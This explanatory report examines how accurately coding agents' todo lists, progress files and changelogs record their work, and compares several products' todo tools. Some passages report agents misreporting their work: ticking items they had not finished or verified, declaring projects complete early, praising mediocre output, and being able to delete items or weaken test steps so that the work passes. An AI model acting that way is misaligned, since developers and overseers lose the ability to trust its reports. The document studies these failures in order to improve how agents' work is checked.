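# How accurately coding agents' todo lists and progress files record their work

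## What these records are and what accuracy means

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to do software work. A developer types a request such as "fix the login bug", and the agent reads the project's files, edits them, runs commands and checks the output until it has a result to give the developer. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, and Cursor.

Many agents also keep records as they work, which may include a todo list with a status beside each item, a file of progress notes, or a changelog. People who did not watch the work use these records to find out what happened, and so does the agent when it resumes the task the next day with no memory of the day before. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers rarely follow each action, so the agent's own account often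 becomes the main source on what changed. Both developers and the agent can therefore rely on a mistake in that account long before anyone checks the code.

### How a coding agent works

The model inside an agent only produces text, so other software has to open the files and run the commands. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex. The program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, instructions and a list of tools, such as one that runs a shell command. The model answers with either a final message or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole thing back. This repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, fixing failing tests takes six steps: run the tests, read the errors, search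 for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again.

The loop always ends with a message to the user, such as Bolin's example, "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The message and the file are separate outputs, so the model can write the message whether or not the file exists.

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) counts the loop, the tools, context management and the guardrails as parts of it. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to resend the history every time. That history has to fit in the context window, which is the maximum amount of text the model can take into account at one time and has to hold both the prompt and the reply. Bolin notes that a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, which may be enough to fill the window.

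When the context window is nearly full, the harness usually performs a compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary so that the work can continue. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code but may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. An agent can also lose context when a session, which is one continuous run of the agent, ends. A new session starts with none of the earlier conversation, unless the user reopens the old session or files carry something over. In both cases, the agent depends on what someone, usually the agent itself, wrote down.

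### Todo lists, progress files and changelogs

A todo list is a list of work items with a status for each, which the agent writes and updates during a task. An invented one, halfway through a job, might look like this:

- [done] write the rate-limit middleware
- [in progress] apply it to the API routes
- [pending] add tests

Anthropic says that a todo item in Claude Code starts as pending, becomes in-progress when work on it begins, and becomes completed when the task finishes successfully. Newer Claude models work without a written list unless the user turns it on.

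A progress file records what the agent has done and what comes next, for later sessions or for people to read. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* includes a sample called progress.txt. Its "Session 3 progress" heading is followed by entries such as "Fixed authentication token validation" and then a next step, to investigate some failing tests. A companion file in a stricter format records each test's status and the totals for all 200 tests (150 passing, 25 failing and 25 not started).

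A changelog lists the changes made to a project, for the people who use or maintain it. An entry might read, "Added: limit of 100 requests per minute for each client."

The final report, the message that closes a piece of work, is similar to these records. Researchers have studied final reports more than todo lists, but their findings don't necessarily apply to todo lists, because an agent writes a final report once, after the work, whereas it writes a todo item before the work and later changes only the status.

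### Why a ticked item is not yet a record of a change

These files contain three kinds of entries. "Add tests" is an intention, and nothing that has happened so far could make it false. "Tests: completed" is a status, which marks something as finished without specifying what. "Created tests/limit.py; 12 tests pass" is a record of a state change and an observed result, and anyone can check both by opening the file and running the tests. A state change is any lasting effect of an agent's action, such as an edited file, an installed package, a changed database or a pushed commit.

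Todo lists use the same words for a plan and for a record of finished work. An agent writes "add tests" before any test exists. Once it ticks the item, those words become the record of what it did, though they include no file name, number or result. Ticking an item is also separate from doing the work. In Claude Code, the agent changes an item's status with one tool call and edits the code with another, and either can happen without the other.

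A todo item marked complete can be inaccurate even if the agent changed the code. Yang and colleagues, who studied final reports and not todo lists, describe a user whose program gave errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist in time. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code called a routine that discarded every database command when each chunk of commands began with a comment. If the agent had ticked off a todo item reading "fix database initialization", that record would have been wrong.

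*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) builds this caution into the design of agent systems. In this scheme, an agent's own report can move a piece of work only as far as "outcome ready", and the work counts as complete only when there is independently observed evidence.

### Correctness, coverage and timeliness

Two fractions and a delay capture most of what people mean when they ask whether such a record is accurate.

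- Correctness = entries marked done that the evidence supports ÷ all entries marked done
- Coverage = actual state changes that the record mentions ÷ all actual state changes
- Timeliness = time of the entry − time of the change it describes

Correctness and coverage resemble precision and recall, the standard measures for search engines, except that correctness counts entries and coverage counts changes. One entry can describe several changes or none. For example, "read the API documentation" may be true without corresponding to any change. A list with a single true entry has a correctness of 100% but may have a coverage close to zero.

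None of this measures whether the work was good. As Yang and colleagues point out, an agent can accurately report an unfinished task or wrongly describe successful work.

The first definition counts an entry as accurate only if the evidence supports it. Yang and colleagues separate claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that go further than the evidence does, and the second kind may still be true. Of the 395 disputed claims they collected from agents' reports, 56 stayed unresolved because the surviving records did not establish the state of the work. The first definition counts entries like these against the list. A researcher who leaves them out of both the numerator and the denominator may get a higher figure from the same list.

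Coverage depends on what counts as a mention. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that wrote two test scripts while working on Django, a framework for building websites. One script captured the settings passed to a database program, and the other ran the whole connection with and without a password. The agent's report mentioned a fake database test but neither named the scripts nor explained that they did different jobs, so it covers both scripts under a loose rule and neither under a strict one. A model that had only the report could not answer which scripts the agent had created and what each did, while a model with the full history answered correctly every time.

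### A worked example

In an invented example, a developer asks an agent to add a rate limit to a web service, which caps how many requests one client may send per minute. When the session ends, the agent has ticked all five items on its todo list.

| Ticked item | What the evidence shows | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Write the rate-limit middleware (code that handles each request before the rest of the service) | The middleware file contains the new code | Yes |
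| Apply it to the API routes | The routes file now calls it | Yes |
| Put the limit in the config | The config file has the new setting | Yes |
| Add tests | tests/limit.py exists and contains tests | Yes |
| All tests pass | The test program printed "12 passed, 1 skipped" | No |

Correctness is 4/5, or 80%. The skipped test might well pass, but nobody has run it. "12 tests pass" would have been a supported entry, though it would have left out the existence of a thirteenth test.

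The agent made eight state changes. It edited the middleware, the routes, the config, a logging helper and the test file, installed a package directly on the machine, created a database table and left a server running. The list includes only the edits to the middleware, the routes, the config and the test file, so coverage is 4/8, or 50%. The missing four are the ones likely to cause problems for the next person. The service may fail on another computer that lacks the package and the table, and the running server may block a new one from starting.

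The count of eight depends on the counting rule, which here is one change per file. Counting each altered function, or each extra package that came with the first, would give a larger denominator and probably lower coverage. Two coverage figures are comparable only if they are based on the same counting rule.

Now suppose the agent edited the routes at 10:05 and ticked everything at 10:40. The final correctness and coverage stay the same, but the routes entry is 35 minutes late, and anyone who looked at the list at 10:20 would have seen nothing marked done. If the session had crashed then, the next agent would have started from a list that left out finished work. Jarmak describes a similar case, in which an agent changes an outside system and its process dies before it records the result. If the change was creating a table, the next agent may try to create it again because the notes don't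 mention it. The delay can also be negative, when an agent ticks an item before doing the work, and the tick is then false until the work is done.

### Types of error

The same example can illustrate the main ways in which a record goes wrong. The last three rows add further invented details.

| Error | Meaning | Example | What it lowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| False completion | An item has the status "done" although the work is missing, partial or unchecked | "All tests pass", with one test skipped | Correctness |
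| Omission | A state change has no entry | The new database table | Coverage |
| Stale entry | The entry was true or intended when the agent wrote it and no longer matches the project | "Limit: 100 per minute", after a later edit made it 60 | Correctness, from the later edit onwards |
| Wrong quantity | The work exists but the number is wrong | "Added 15 tests", when the file has 13 | Correctness |
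| Wrong target | The action happened to something other than what the entry names | "Limited the login route", when the edit touched the logout route | Correctness, and coverage too, since the real change has no entry |

Wrong quantities can take a while to correct. One of the cases that Yang and colleagues traced began with miscounted todos, and the correction continued through a recount and a later pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project). Wrong targets are harder to spot than missing work, because a reviewer who looks for evidence of work will find some. A stale entry was correct when it was written, so its accuracy depends on when somebody checks it.

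### What a record can be checked against

Evidence for an entry has to match the claim's object, conditions and state, as Yang and colleagues ask. For example, a test run from before the last edit does not support a claim about the code after that edit.

The usual evidence of file changes is a diff, a line-by-line comparison of two saved states of a project, produced by a version-control system such as Git. Anthropic recommends Git to agents' users as a log of the work across sessions. However, a plain `git diff` leaves out new files until someone adds them to Git. A final diff also omits changes that the agent made and later reversed. *Before the First Edit?* (2026), a study of when guidance reaches coding agents, acknowledges this limitation in its own method. And a diff doesn't show whether a change works, so the useless database fix described above would have produced a normal-looking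 diff.

Some harnesses keep their own record of edits, but these records have gaps of their own. Claude Code saves copies of files so that users can undo changes, but it tracks only edits made with its file-editing tools. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* gives `sed -i`, which rewrites a file in place from the shell, as an example of a command whose changes aren't tracked. Anthropic says the copies usually also leave out edits by subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts) and edits made outside the session.

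Command output shows what the agent ran and what came back. Claude Code writes every tool call and result to a file on the user's computer, so a checker can consult them even after compaction has removed them from the model's context. But a command that names a file may write nothing or write to a different file, and its output describes only one moment. Test results are a particularly useful kind of command output, but they cover only what the tests check. Jarmak opens with a reviewer who sees a small diff and passing tests but cannot tell whether the tests exercised the behaviour that mattered. The lack of a test is weak evidence against a claim, and Yang and colleagues did not count a claim as unfaithful for that reason alone.

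For everything else, someone has to inspect the outside systems, for example by querying the database for its tables or listing the programs running on the machine. That shows the present state but often not who caused it or when, and it requires access that a reviewer may not have. Claude Code's saved copies cannot cover databases, deployments or other remote systems.

A list's score depends on the evidence it is checked against. In the rate-limit example, a diff that includes new files shows five changes, and the list reflects four of them, so its coverage is 80%. When the list is checked against everything the agent did, its coverage is 50%.

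## What the todo tools store

The format of a todo list limits what anyone can learn from it. If a tool accepts only a sentence and a status for each item, there is no separate field for the name of the file that the agent edited. Product documentation, published prompts and open source code show these formats in some detail, but they don't show how often the entries are right.

Despite their different names, the todo tools store similar data. An item is usually a short text with a status, both written by the model. None of the tools whose fields are public has a field for changed files, commands or test results. A "completed" status is therefore the model's own claim, unless a user intervenes or has set up a check.

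### TodoWrite

Claude Code's first todo tool was TodoWrite. Anthropic's *Todo Lists*, a guide for developers who build applications on Claude Code, gives each item three fields. `content` holds the task, `activeForm` holds the wording that a display shows while the work is under way, and `status` is pending, in_progress or completed. An invented call for the rate-limit job might contain this:

```
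todos: [
  { content: "Write the middleware",
    activeForm: "Writing the middleware",
    status: "completed" },
  { content: "Add tests",
    activeForm: "Adding tests",
    status: "in_progress" }
]
```

Each call to the tool replaces the whole list. To mark "Add tests" as completed, the model has to write out every item again, and it can reword or omit items when it does.

The sample progress display in Anthropic's guide keeps only the latest list and prints the number of completed items over the total. If four of five items are complete and the model's next call omits the unfinished one, the display goes from 4/5 to 4/4 and the job looks finished. The earlier call is still in the session's log, but someone has to compare the two lists to notice the missing item.

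The list is also short-lived. Anthropic described it in April 2026 as a session's checklist, and the guide adds that todos disappear when all the tasks in a group are complete. A user who returns after the work is done may find no list.

### The Task tools

Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (April 2026) explains why the company replaced TodoWrite. The developers had introduced the list to keep the model on track and show users its progress. Claude still often forgot what it had to do, so they made the harness insert a reminder every five turns. With later models the reminders became a problem, because Claude tended to stick to the list even when it had reason to change course. Claude Opus 4.5 had also become much better at using subagents, and it was unclear how several agents could coordinate on one todo list.

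The replacement is a set of four tools:

- TaskCreate adds one item, with a subject, a description and optional metadata.
- TaskUpdate changes one item, which the model identifies by a number. It can change the status or the text, name an owner, or state which items have to wait for which others.
- TaskList returns the current list.
- TaskGet returns the full details of one item.

The three statuses are unchanged. To remove an item, the model sets its status to "deleted". This makes the history easier to follow than TodoWrite's, because dropping an item now takes an explicit call that stays in the log. Someone who sees only the final list still can't tell that a deleted item existed.

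The metadata field is the closest thing in Claude Code to a place for evidence. A developer could instruct the model to put a Git commit identifier or the path of a test log there. Anthropic's guide doesn't include such an instruction, and the model could write "12 tests pass" in the description without having run a test. An unofficial account of the program's internals by delamain14 shows each task in its own small file, and the metadata in its example consists of two times and a priority.

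### What an application sees

An application built on Claude Code receives a stream of messages while the agent works, including a structured block for every tool call. Companies can use these blocks to show progress or keep a log. Anthropic warns of two ways to misread the blocks.

Claude Code assigns an item's identifying number only after the model calls the tool to create the item, so the number appears in the tool's result and not in the call. A log that prints only calls would contain lines such as "+ Add tests" and, later, "3 -> completed", with nothing to connect them. The application has to pair each call with its result to identify item 3 as "Add tests".

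Second, the stream shows each call exactly as the model wrote it. If the model writes `task_id` instead of `taskId`, Claude Code corrects the name before running the tool, but the stream keeps the original. An application that looks only for `taskId` can miss an update that took effect.

### Codex, Kilo Code, OpenCode and Cursor

OpenAI's Codex has a tool called `update_plan`. A copy of its source code, *plan tool* (2025), defines each item as a step and a status, with the same three statuses as Claude Code. Each call contains the full list and may include one explanation for the whole update. The code rejects unrecognised fields, so a model that tried to add `files_changed` to an item would get an error. The model can record file names only in the text of a step or the explanation.

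The definition the model receives is just as brief. In *plan tool.rs* from agcodex, a program derived from Codex, the status field is described as "One of: pending, in_progress, completed", and the step field has no description. Neither field includes criteria for when a step counts as completed.

Applications get slightly more than the model writes. The Codex SDK reference page *Codex.Events.TurnPlanUpdated* describes an event that contains the steps, their statuses and the explanation, plus identifiers for the conversation and the turn. The event doesn't include the agent's work, but a checker could use the identifiers to look up what the agent did in the turn when it marked a step complete.

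*The `update_plan` Tool Goes Opt-In* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex displays the plan to the user in the terminal, and that the harness refers to it in the prompts for compaction and for continuing a long task, so that the model doesn't repeat finished steps. But if the model has ticked a step by mistake, the tick can remain in the plan after compaction while the command output that contradicts it drops out of the context window.

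Kilo Code, a coding agent with a chat interface, gives users more control over the list. Kilo Code's *Task Todo List* describes the current version, in which a tool called todowrite replaces the whole checklist on each update. Users can reword items, add or remove steps and change statuses before approving an update, so a completed item may reflect a person's judgement as well as the model's. Users may also approve an update without checking it, and they can skip approval by letting the tool run automatically. Claude Code has no approval step by default, since neither TodoWrite nor TaskUpdate needs the user's permission.

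An earlier description of OpenCode on the documentation site Mintlify covers two tools, todowrite and todoread, and adds a fourth status, "cancelled", for tasks that are no longer needed. That status is useful because it distinguishes abandoned work from work the agent stopped mentioning. OpenCode's current *Tools* page describes each built-in tool but lists no todo tool. OpenCode has probably withdrawn the todo tools, although an omission is weaker evidence than an announcement.

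There is less public information about Cursor's tool, and it comes mostly from the user forum. In the thread *To-do lists don't work*, a user got a list only after asking for the tool by name, todo_write, and then wrote a standing rule so that Cursor would use it. According to a reply in another thread, *Cursor does not use a to-do list*, there is a known issue in which lists may fail to update, fail to mark tasks complete correctly, or show empty text. Switching models seemed to make the problem worse for one user. A list can therefore be wrong because of a fault in the software around the model, even when the model has done the work.

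Other tools use the same minimal format. Google's Gemini CLI *Todo tool (`write_todos`)* takes a complete new list on each call and gives each item a description and a status. The Agent Client Protocol's *agent plan*, part of a standard for connecting agents to code editors, adds a priority of high, medium or low. It also lets agents define their own statuses, so an agent could label an item "_verified". The editor would display the label, but it would still come from the agent.

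The table sets out the five products' tools. "None described" means that the public descriptions mention no such thing.

| Tool | Fields of an item | Field for evidence | Who sets the status | Check on "completed" | Where the list is and how long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, TodoWrite | Task, display wording, status | No | Model | None described | In the session; disappears once a group of tasks is complete |
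| Claude Code, Task tools | Subject, description, display wording, status, owner, dependencies, metadata | No, but metadata could hold some | Model | None by default; users can add one | One file per task, by an unofficial account; lifetime not stated |
| Codex, update_plan | Step, status; one explanation per call | No; the code rejects extra fields | Model | Must be one of three allowed values | In Codex's own plan state; lasts across turns and compaction |
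| Kilo Code, todowrite | Text, status | None described | Model, or user at approval | User's approval, which is optional | In the chat; Kilo Code calls it persistent |
| OpenCode, earlier todowrite | Text, status | None described | Model | None described | In the session |
| Cursor, todo_write | Text, status, going by forum posts | None described | Agent | None described | Not stated |

Some agents keep the list in an ordinary file instead, as Manus does with its todo.md. A file can outlast the session, but its contents still depend on what the model writes.

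### Instructions to keep the list current

The model sets the statuses, so the makers of these tools rely on instructions to keep them accurate. *Initial planning tool (#1753)*, the change that introduced update_plan to Codex, included a prompt with instructions for the model to begin with a short list of one-sentence steps, keep "exactly one `in_progress` step until everything is done", and call the tool again whenever it finished a step. OpenCode's earlier description also limited work in progress to one item at a time.

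A model that follows these rules keeps a timely list that also shows what the agent is working on. The rules discourage batching, where the agent finishes several tasks and then ticks them all off in one call, as in the rate-limit example at 10:40.

Kilo Code's *update_todo_list*, which documents an earlier version of its tool, tells the model to mark tasks as completed immediately after confirming that they are done. But it also presents batch updates as a feature and recommends changing several statuses together when moving between tasks. "Design database schema and API endpoints" is pending in its first sample list and completed in the second. If these are successive calls, a person watching the list would never have seen that task marked in progress.

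Reminders repeat such instructions, or the list itself, later in the session. Kilo Code adds a table of todos, headed "REMINDERS", to the background information that the model receives. Claude Code's reminders are also plain text. *Claude Code System Prompt and Tool Descriptions*, published by the GitHub user sergeyk, includes a captured request to Claude Opus 4 in which a reminder from the harness sits inside the user's message. Repeating an instruction may help when the original is many thousands of words back, but the model can disregard a reminder like any other text.

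### Why an instruction is not a check

A check is code that runs regardless of what the model writes and can reject the result. Claude Code's editing tool has several. To change a file, the model supplies the old text and the new text. Anthropic says the old text has to match the file exactly, and even one wrong space makes the edit fail. The old text also has to occur only once in the file, unless the model asks to replace every occurrence. If the model gets a line wrong, it receives an error and has to look at the file again.

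The todo tools don't check whether an item's status matches the project. When a model sends "Add tests: completed", the tool doesn't look for a test file. Kilo Code's earlier tool did validate its input, but it checked the form of the list, such as whether the status brackets were correct, and not the state of the project. The type definitions in Codex don't even enforce the rule of one active item, which a program could check by counting, so they accept a plan with three steps in progress.

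Claude Code lets users add their own checks through hooks, which are programs that the harness runs automatically at certain points. The TaskCompleted hook runs when an agent tries to mark a task as completed. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, it receives the task's number and subject, and sometimes its description. If the hook ends with exit code 2, the task stays open and the model receives the hook's error message. Anthropic's example runs the project's test suite and blocks completion if the tests fail.

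That example would catch some false completions, but it runs the same tests for every task. "Put the limit in the config" passes whenever the tests pass, even if the config file hasn't changed. Test programs also commonly report success when they have skipped a test, so the hook would have accepted "All tests pass" in the rate-limit example. A stricter hook would check each task against the evidence that task requires. Tasks have no field for listing this evidence, though the user could require it in the description. A separate hook, TaskCreated, can reject new tasks that lack a description.

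A hook can also make a log less accurate if the log prints the model's requests without checking their results. The application's message stream contains the model's request to mark the task completed. If the hook causes the harness to refuse that request, the log would still show the task as completed.

In agent teams, where several agents work on one job, the same TaskCompleted hook runs when an agent finishes its turn with tasks still in progress. Anthropic describes this as one of the situations in which a task "is being marked as completed", so an item in a team's list may close because an agent stopped working, even if that agent never declared the item done.

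This documentation and the published prompts describe intended use, so they can't show how models behave. For example, Anthropic writes that Claude marks a todo as completed "when the task finishes successfully", but the tool would accept the same status after a failure. Measuring how often models tick items early, late or wrongly requires logs of real sessions, and testing whether a plan tool improves the work requires experiments.

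### The change in defaults in 2026

Until recently, a todo list was a standard part of a Claude Code session. Thepete's *Claude Code Tools* lists TodoWrite among the 18 tools available to the model on December 9, 2025. By April 2026, interactive sessions used the Task tools instead. In August, Anthropic stopped making either available by default on Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.233 Major Update* (2026).

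According to Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026, Claude Code provides the task tools by default only on Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models. The tools are off by default for all other models, including any whose name Claude Code doesn't recognise. Anthropic says that newer models keep track of multi-step work without a written list, and advises developers to turn the tools on only when their application reads the tool calls to log activity or display progress. Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_ENABLE_TODO_TOOLS=1` is one way to turn them on.

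Within weeks, OpenAI made a similar change to Codex, where the plan tool is now off unless the user enables it. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI v0.152.0* that OpenAI merged the change on August 31 and released it the next day. Vaughan gives a different reason from Anthropic's. Many teams had connected Codex to an outside task tracker, such as Linear or Jira, which gave the model two places to record progress. It sometimes updated only one, so the plan in Codex and the team's board could show different progress for the same step. Vaughan gives no figures for how often this happened.

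Anthropic's explanation concerns whether the model needs a list to do the work. People who read the list afterwards have a different need, and they have less to read when the model works without one. Under the new defaults, a long, successful session can end without a single todo item. An application that counts todo updates then receives none and gets no error message. The sample display in Anthropic's older guide prints nothing when the list is empty, so it would look the same after three hours of work as at the start.

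Without the Task tools, teams can also lose checks that depend on the list. Anthropic says the TaskCreated hook doesn't run in a session without these tools. A TaskCompleted hook that waits for the model to tick an item would have nothing to trigger it either, so a team that relied on it to run tests could lose that safeguard without noticing. The team can turn the tools back on or move the tests to a Stop hook, which doesn't depend on the list. A Stop hook runs when the agent finishes responding and can send it back to work, but after eight such continuations in a row without a tool call, Claude Code ends the turn anyway.

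In Codex, the change can leave behind a list that looks current. A user can still review and approve a plan before the work starts, because Codex creates that plan without update_plan. But with update_plan off, the plan stays as it was at approval while the agent carries out the steps. In the terms used for the rate-limit example, its coverage is zero however much the agent has done, and its correctness is undefined because no item is ticked. Telling the agent in a project's instruction file to update the plan after each step doesn't help, because the model still reads the instruction but no longer has the tool to follow it.

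Turning the tools back on restores the list, but Anthropic's guide doesn't indicate whether newer models keep it as carefully as the older ones did. The change also affects how to read earlier research, because a study of todo lists in Claude Code sessions from 2025 describes records that newer models no longer produce by default.

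## What builders report about lists and progress files

Companies that build agents can read their own logs, and a few have described what happened when they relied on an agent's list or notes. Manus, Cognition and Anthropic each tried this in 2025, and each found a reason to change the method or limit its use. Their reports mostly concern the lists and notes themselves, but Anthropic's later work on agents that review finished software deals with the related problem of how an agent judges what it has made.

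### The todo.md file in Manus

Manus is a general-purpose agent that writes files, runs commands and browses the web in a virtual machine. Ji (2025), who co-founded Manus and designed its harness, reports in *Context Engineering for AI Agents* that a typical task takes about 50 tool calls. Ji also explains why the agent kept a file called todo.md during complex tasks and ticked off items as it went.

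The purpose was to keep the model focused on the user's request. Models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long prompt, and after 40 tool calls, dozens of web pages and command outputs may follow the request. Each time the agent rewrites todo.md, it repeats its goals at the end of the context, where the model is more likely to take them into account. Ji calls this "a deliberate mechanism to manipulate attention".

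Suppose a user asks for a report on ten companies, with a comparison table at the end. When the agent reaches the eighth company, the recent text no longer mentions the table. If the agent then rewrites its todo list, "add the comparison table" appears in the recent text again.

A todo list can keep an agent's attention on its goals without being a good record of its work. The ticks matter somewhat, since a wrong tick hides an unfinished goal, and an open item for finished work may lead the agent to repeat it. But the list works just as well as a reminder if it never mentions an installed package or a server that is still running. Builders who use lists to steer the model's attention therefore have some reason to care whether the items are correct, but hardly any to care whether the list covers everything the agent did.

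Rewriting the list also leaves old versions in the context, because Manus adds to the context without editing earlier parts. It does this because model providers charge less for text they have already processed, and a change near the beginning forces them to process everything after it again. Ji gives the prices for Claude Sonnet at the time as $0.30 per million tokens for repeated text and $3 for new text. The old versions of the list would remain until the harness shortens the context. This suits a reminder, because the latest version comes last.

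The problem Manus reports with todo.md is that its agent spent too many actions and tokens updating it. In *Transcribed Webinar on Context Engineering By YiChao (Peak) Ji From Manus*, Ji recalls that around March or April 2025, "maybe one third of the action" in some task logs was updating the list. *Context Engineering for AI Agents: Part 2* (Schmid, 2025), which summarizes lessons from the same webinar, puts the waste at about 30% of tokens.

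These figures measure different things, but both could be roughly right. If a third of the calls in a 50-call task update the list, that is about 17 updates. The text of 17 short lists is a small part of what the model reads. But each update normally takes another call to the model, and every call includes the whole history so far. If the updates are spread evenly over the task, the calls for them account for about a third of all the text the model processes. Ji was speaking from memory about some tasks, and neither account includes measurements.

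By October 2025, Manus had replaced todo.md with a planner, a separate agent that the main agent calls like a tool. According to Schmid, the planner returns a structured plan, and the harness adds the plan to the context only when the main agent needs it. Ji says that todo.md can still produce good results, so the change was about efficiency. Ji also values having the planner review the work from an outside perspective, but didn't explain how the planner learns that a step is finished. If the planner reads only the main agent's account, it will probably accept the mistakes in that account.

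The summaries that Manus writes when its context fills up are closer to a record of changes than todo.md was. The model fills in a form with fixed fields, and Ji gives as examples the files the agent has modified, the user's goal and the point where the agent left off. Ji's team tried many prompts for free-form summaries before finding that a form gave more stable output. An empty field for modified files is also easier to notice than a missing sentence in a paragraph, though the model can still fill in the field and omit one of five files. Manus sometimes saves the full history to a log file before summarising, and the agent can search that log if the summary seems incomplete.

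### Anthropic's progress file and feature list

Manus used its list within a single task. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes records that let an agent continue a project across sessions.

One of the test projects was a clone of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. Anthropic found that even Claude Opus 4.5, running in a loop with only a short request, did not build a production-quality app. It failed in two main ways. Early in a project, the agent tried to build everything at once and ran out of context partway through, leaving features half-built and undocumented. The next session had to guess what had happened and spent much of its time getting the basic app to work again. Compaction didn't prevent this, because the summaries weren't always clear enough. Later in a project, a new session would see that many features existed and declare the job done.

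The first failure is an extreme case of low coverage, since the project contained changes that no record mentioned. The second is a false completion of the whole project, which an agent can make without ticking any items if it treats the presence of code as a sign that the work is finished.

Anthropic's solution begins with a special first session, which it calls the initializer. This session doesn't build features. It prepares four things for the sessions that follow:

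- `init.sh`, a script that starts the app's development server
- `claude-progress.txt`, a log of what the agents have done
- a Git repository, whose first commit shows which files the initializer added
- a feature list in JSON, a strict text format that programs can read

The later sessions, which Anthropic calls the coding agent, have the same tools and system prompt as the initializer. They differ only in the user's opening prompt, which has instructions to work on one feature at a time and leave the project ready for another developer to take over.

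For the claude.ai clone, the feature list contained more than 200 features, and every one started as failing. In the same format, an entry for the rate-limit example would look like this:

```
{
  "category": "functional",
  "description": "Each client can send 100 requests a minute",
  "steps": [
    "Send 100 requests from one client in a minute",
    "Check that the server answers all of them",
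    "Send one more request",
    "Check that the server refuses it"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

This is more informative than a todo item such as "write the rate-limit middleware". It describes how the finished software should behave, so an agent can't satisfy it just by writing code. It also includes steps for checking that behavior, which another agent or a person can repeat. Because the initial value is false, an agent that fails to update the list makes the project look less complete than it is. The next session may then waste time on a finished feature, but the missed update won't cause it to skip unfinished work.

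However, the list does not record state changes, so an entry can pass without any mention of the files the agent edited or the packages it installed. Anthropic uses the Git history and the progress file to track those changes. Git records the committed files regardless of what the agent writes about them, while the progress file contains only what the agent chooses to include.

A coding session combines the three records. Going by Anthropic's post and a later talk by two of its engineers, Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, it runs roughly as follows:

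1. The agent checks which directory it is in, since it may edit only the files there.
2. It reads the progress file, the feature list and the recent Git history.
3. It runs `init.sh` to start the server and tests the basics. In the chat clone, this meant opening a new chat, sending a message and receiving a reply.
4. It chooses the most important feature that doesn't pass yet.
5. It builds the feature and tests it in a browser.
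6. If the feature works, the agent sets `passes` to true, commits the code with a descriptive message and adds a summary to the progress file.

The third step is a small check on the previous session's notes. If the notes describe a working chat but the chat is broken, the agent finds out before building on it. Anthropic says that starting a new feature right away would probably have made such a problem worse.

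#### The rules for changing "passes"

The coding agent may edit the feature list only by changing the value of `passes`, and it should set it to true only after careful testing. Anthropic reinforces this with strong language, and its guide to the Claude 4 models recommends similar wording, such as "It is unacceptable to remove or edit tests".

The rule addresses a weakness that TodoWrite shares, which is that an agent can make a project look finished by deleting the remaining items. An agent can get a similar result by weakening a feature's steps until the feature passes.

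Anthropic chose JSON for the same reason. After some experiments, it found that the model was less likely to inappropriately change or overwrite a JSON file than one in Markdown, the lightly formatted text that agents often use for notes, but it doesn't report how much less likely. Prabaker and Wilson add that the format doesn't prevent destructive edits, so the model can still break the rule. Violations are easy to detect afterwards, because Git can show whether anything other than a `passes` value has changed.

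Anthropic's guide recommends structured formats such as JSON for test results and task status, and free text for progress notes. The notes in `claude-progress.txt` therefore have no fixed fields, so the format doesn't require the agent to list every file or mention a failed attempt.

#### Features that passed without a proper test

Claude also tended to mark features as complete without testing them properly. It often ran some tests, such as unit tests, which check small pieces of code, or a `curl` command, which sends a single request to the server. But it could still fail to notice that the feature didn't work from end to end, the way a person would use it.

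In the rate-limit example, a unit test might confirm that the counting function returns "refuse" on the 101st request. If no route calls that function, the server will still accept the request. The test result is correct, but it supports a narrower claim than the one in the feature list.

Anthropic reports that results improved dramatically when it gave Claude a browser automation tool and told it to test as a human user would, but again gives no figures. Some errors remained because the tool couldn't show Claude everything, including the browser's built-in alert boxes. Features that used these boxes tended to have more bugs. A value of true in `passes` therefore means at most that the feature passed the checks the agent could run.

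An entry can also go out of date. A change for feature 150 may break feature 40, whose entry stays marked true until someone repeats its steps. The basic test at the start of each session would catch a broken chat window but could easily miss a fault in a rarely used setting.

A long list can cause trouble even when its statuses are right, because a feature can pass every step and still be one that nobody should have built. Wilson says the initializer wrote down hundreds of features at the start, so later sessions had to carry out its mistaken design decisions.

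### A separate agent to judge the work

In the 2025 design, the agent that built a feature also decided whether it passed. Anthropic reported in a 2026 follow-up that agents asked to evaluate their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when a human could see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst on matters of taste such as visual design, but agents also showed poor judgement on tasks whose results a test could verify.

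This finding is in some tension with Anthropic's guide to the Claude 4 models, which describes Sonnet 4.5 as giving "fact-based progress reports rather than self-celebratory updates". But the guide is about the tone of routine updates, while the follow-up is about what happens when someone asks for a verdict, and an agent could be modest in tone and still approve a broken feature.

The new harness divided the work among three agents. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. A generator built the software in sprints, each on one feature. An evaluator then tested the running application by clicking through its pages as a user would, using the browser control tool Playwright, and by checking the server's responses and the state of the database.

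Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed on a contract. The generator then wrote the code. In one project, the contract for the third sprint contained 27 criteria for a single part of the program. After the sprint, the evaluator graded the result on functionality, visual design and other qualities. If any score fell below a fixed threshold, the sprint failed and the generator received a list of faults.

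The contract defines what "done" means before work starts. An agent that writes its own todo list can decide afterwards that "build the level editor" meant only drawing the screen, but 27 agreed criteria make that much harder.

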